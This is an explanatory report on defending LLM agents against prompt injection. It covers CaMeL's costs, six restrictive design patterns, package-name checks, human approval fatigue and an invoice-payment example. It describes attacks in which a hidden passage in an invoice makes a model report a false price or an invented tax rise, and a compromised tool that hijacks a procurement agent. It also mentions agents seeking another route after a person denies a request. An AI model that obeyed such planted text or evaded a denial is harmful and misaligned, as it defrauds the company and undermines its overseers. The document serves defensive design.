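Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks. Protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Much of this loss occurs because CaMeL's planner has to write the program before an invoice is opened, whereas an ordinary agent can read an odd invoice and change its approach. The planner also needs the format of each tool's output in advance. The researchers had to add this information to the tool descriptions in both of their benchmarks, and a company would have to do the same once for its own tools.

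They also ran 949 attacks on each model in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. The average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and zero with the separate channels. The zero is weak evidence by itself, because the attacks were fixed and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection. The argument from the design is the stronger evidence, and the experiment mainly confirms that the program behaves as designed.

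All these tests ran without any security policies, so the task figures leave out the work that a strict payment policy would block. A company could well lose more work than these figures show.

### Six patterns and what each gives up

CaMeL is one of several ways to restrict an agent. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so their patterns limit what an agent can do.

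| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any answer based on what it finds | Get the wrong action from the list, by controlling the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | Changing course after reading something unexpected | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
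| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or a number | Free text, and comparisons between documents by the reading model | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted values by name, without seeing them | Planning that depends on the content | Put false content into those values |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Steps that it cannot foresee | Put false content into the program's values |
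| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Replies that take account of the exact wording of the request | Influence the database query made from the request |

One of the paper's examples resembles the furniture maker's. An agent has to find this month's invoices among a company's files and email the information to the accounts department. In a naive design, a planted file could make the agent read other files and send them to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can still cause the model to count it as an invoice, but its author could have achieved the same result by writing an invoice.

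The patterns cause the least loss when the work is the same every day. The furniture maker does not need a model to plan how to process an invoice, because a programmer can write those steps once. The loss that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured applies mostly to assistants that receive a new kind of task with every request.

### Checking outputs: the case of package names

None of these designs makes an output true, but for some outputs, ordinary code can check the part that matters. Software package names are about the easiest case, because a program can look up each suggested name in the public registry and reject any that is not there.

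Remedies inside the model are much less dependable. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small open models in four programming languages. Giving the models retrieved package information reduced the rate of invented package names in only 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language.

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds the lookup into text generation. When a model starts to write a package name in an installation command, the program blocks every token that cannot lead to a name on a given list. In tests on five small models, the rate of invented names fell to zero, and generation took between 7% and 28% longer. The zero follows from the design, but only for the commands that the program monitors. The tested version handled one Python installation command and ignored the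 files in which many projects list their packages. A model that cannot write an invented name may instead write a real but unsuitable one.

Neither kind of lookup catches a name that an attacker has already registered, so Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, added a second check for suspicious features in existing packages. About half of the 179 suggestions their system flagged named packages already in the registry, and a plain lookup would have let those through.

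That half probably overstates the danger, because many of the flagged suggestions may have been correct code. The most frequent name on the list, with 36 of the 90 flags, is "pil", the correct way to refer to the package Pillow in Python code. Five other names are also the normal way to refer to well-known packages, and together the six account for 54 of the 90 flags.

The second check is also easier to fool than the first. About 82% of its signal comes from the number of people who maintain the package and whether it links to a page on the code-sharing site GitHub, both of which an attacker could arrange in an afternoon.

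*PackMonitor* accepts any list, so a company can strengthen the check by using a list of packages that its staff have reviewed. That list would leave out an attacker's new package, along with any useful new package that nobody had reviewed yet. Even an old copy of the public registry helps, because it contains no packages registered after the copy was made.

The same limits apply to the payment form. Checking that the account number is on file prevents payment to an account that the model invented, but not to one that a fraudster had already persuaded an employee to add.

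### Human approval

When code cannot check an output, companies usually ask a person to approve it. Several studies from 2026 describe how approval fatigue sets in among people who review agents' actions.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the user could not tell from the request what the action would do. For example, the request might show a command to run a script but not the script's contents. The study covered only failures, so it cannot show how often approval works.

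In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust. The study also notes that agents look for another route when a person denies a request, so the payment system itself has to enforce the denial. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. The rest would have trouble finding out later what they had approved.

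Approval works better when people see fewer requests and better information. If a clerk spends two minutes on each of 20,000 invoices a year, the reviews take about 670 hours, and the clerk approves nearly all of them. If ordinary code passes the simple invoices and holds the other 5% for the clerk, the clerk gets about four a day and can spend ten minutes on each, which takes about 170 hours a year. If the code holds 20%, the reviews take about 670 hours again and no time is saved.

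The request should show facts from the company's own records, such as the contract price next to the invoiced price, separately from the model's explanation. The company can also measure how often its reviewers catch doctored invoices by adding some to the queue. If they catch 48 of 60 over a year, their detection rate is roughly 80%.

### The invoice assistant with limits

The furniture maker can now rebuild its assistant. A programmer writes the steps, so it needs no planner. A model reads one invoice at a time, without tools or network access, and returns the order number, unit price and total. Code rejects any output in the wrong format. It then looks up the contract price, the quantity the warehouse recorded as delivered, and the supplier's account, all in files that the model cannot change. If the invoice agrees with these records, the code prepares a payment for the contract price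 times the delivered quantity, once per order. If anything differs, a clerk gets the invoice. The code, instead of the prompt, also sends invoices above €5,000 to a manager.

Suppose the dishonest bookkeeper sends the invoice for 400 crates at €21. If the model reads it correctly, the code finds that the price doesn't match the €12 on the order and holds the invoice. If the hidden passage makes the model return a price of €12 and a total of €4,800, the company pays €4,800, which is what it owes. No model output can lead to an automatic payment of more than €4,800 for this order.

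Developers can test that claim with a stand-in for the model. The tests do not depend on the model's behaviour, so they remain valid when the supplier changes the model without notice.

| What ordinary tests can now check | What remains |
|---|---|
| No automatic payment exceeds the contract price times the delivered quantity | Wrong entries in the contract file or the warehouse records |
| Money goes only to accounts on file | An employee whom a fraudster persuades to change an account |
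| The model has no tools and no network access | An undiscovered flaw in the isolation, as in Copilot's sandbox |
| The clerk sees the model's note as plain text, without links or images | A note that is false or slanted |
| Every held invoice appears in a clerk's queue | A clerk who approves it for a bad reason, or a queue that grows too long |

The invented tax rise is still a problem because, after the code holds the invoice, the clerk reads the model's false explanation. If the clerk and then the manager believe it, the company loses €3,600 even though every safeguard has worked. The company could require the official tax rate before anyone can release such a payment, but somebody has to think of that rule and every other rule like it.

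The assistant also does less than its buyers probably hoped. It saves typing by reading invoices in any layout, but a clerk still handles the unusual ones that no simple rule covers.

### Official guidance

Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C sets out four steps and aligns them with TS 104 223, a European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standard on baseline security requirements for AI systems. The first is awareness among developers and the people who own the risk. The second and most important is secure design, which includes the privilege rule and limits in ordinary code.

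The third step is to make attacks harder, for example by marking which parts of the prompt are data. David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase. He also warns buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. The last step is monitoring. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early sign of one. In the rebuilt assistant, several oddly formatted invoices from one supplier would be the equivalent sign.

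In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), is stricter than David C's post. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval, and they should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Until standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

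One scenario in the guidance involves a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent gains its privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. This is why the furniture maker's model must not have write access to the contract file. An attacker who could change €12 to €21 there would get the higher price past the price check without touching the payment code.

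The guidance lists dozens of measures, from injection filters to cryptographic signatures, without ranking them or giving evidence of how well each one works. Some are weaker than they look, such as approval by several agents, which it suggests for moderately risky actions. Agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes. A small company would do better to start with permissions and payment limits, because it can verify those itself.

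### Uses to decline

The furniture maker can apply David C's test to each version of its assistant by asking whether it can tolerate the residual risk. It should reject the version that pays whatever the model approves, because one successful prompt injection would let the bookkeeper set the price. The version with limits is acceptable if the company can tolerate an occasional overpayment that both a clerk and a manager have approved.

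Some uses have no safeguard equivalent to a payment limit. Suppose the company wanted the assistant to read suppliers' fire-safety certificates and tell the workshop which foam it may put in sofas. A wrong answer could put unsafe foam in thousands of homes. An expert could check every certificate, but then the assistant would save little work. Without that check, the company would be relying entirely on the model, so it should decline that use.
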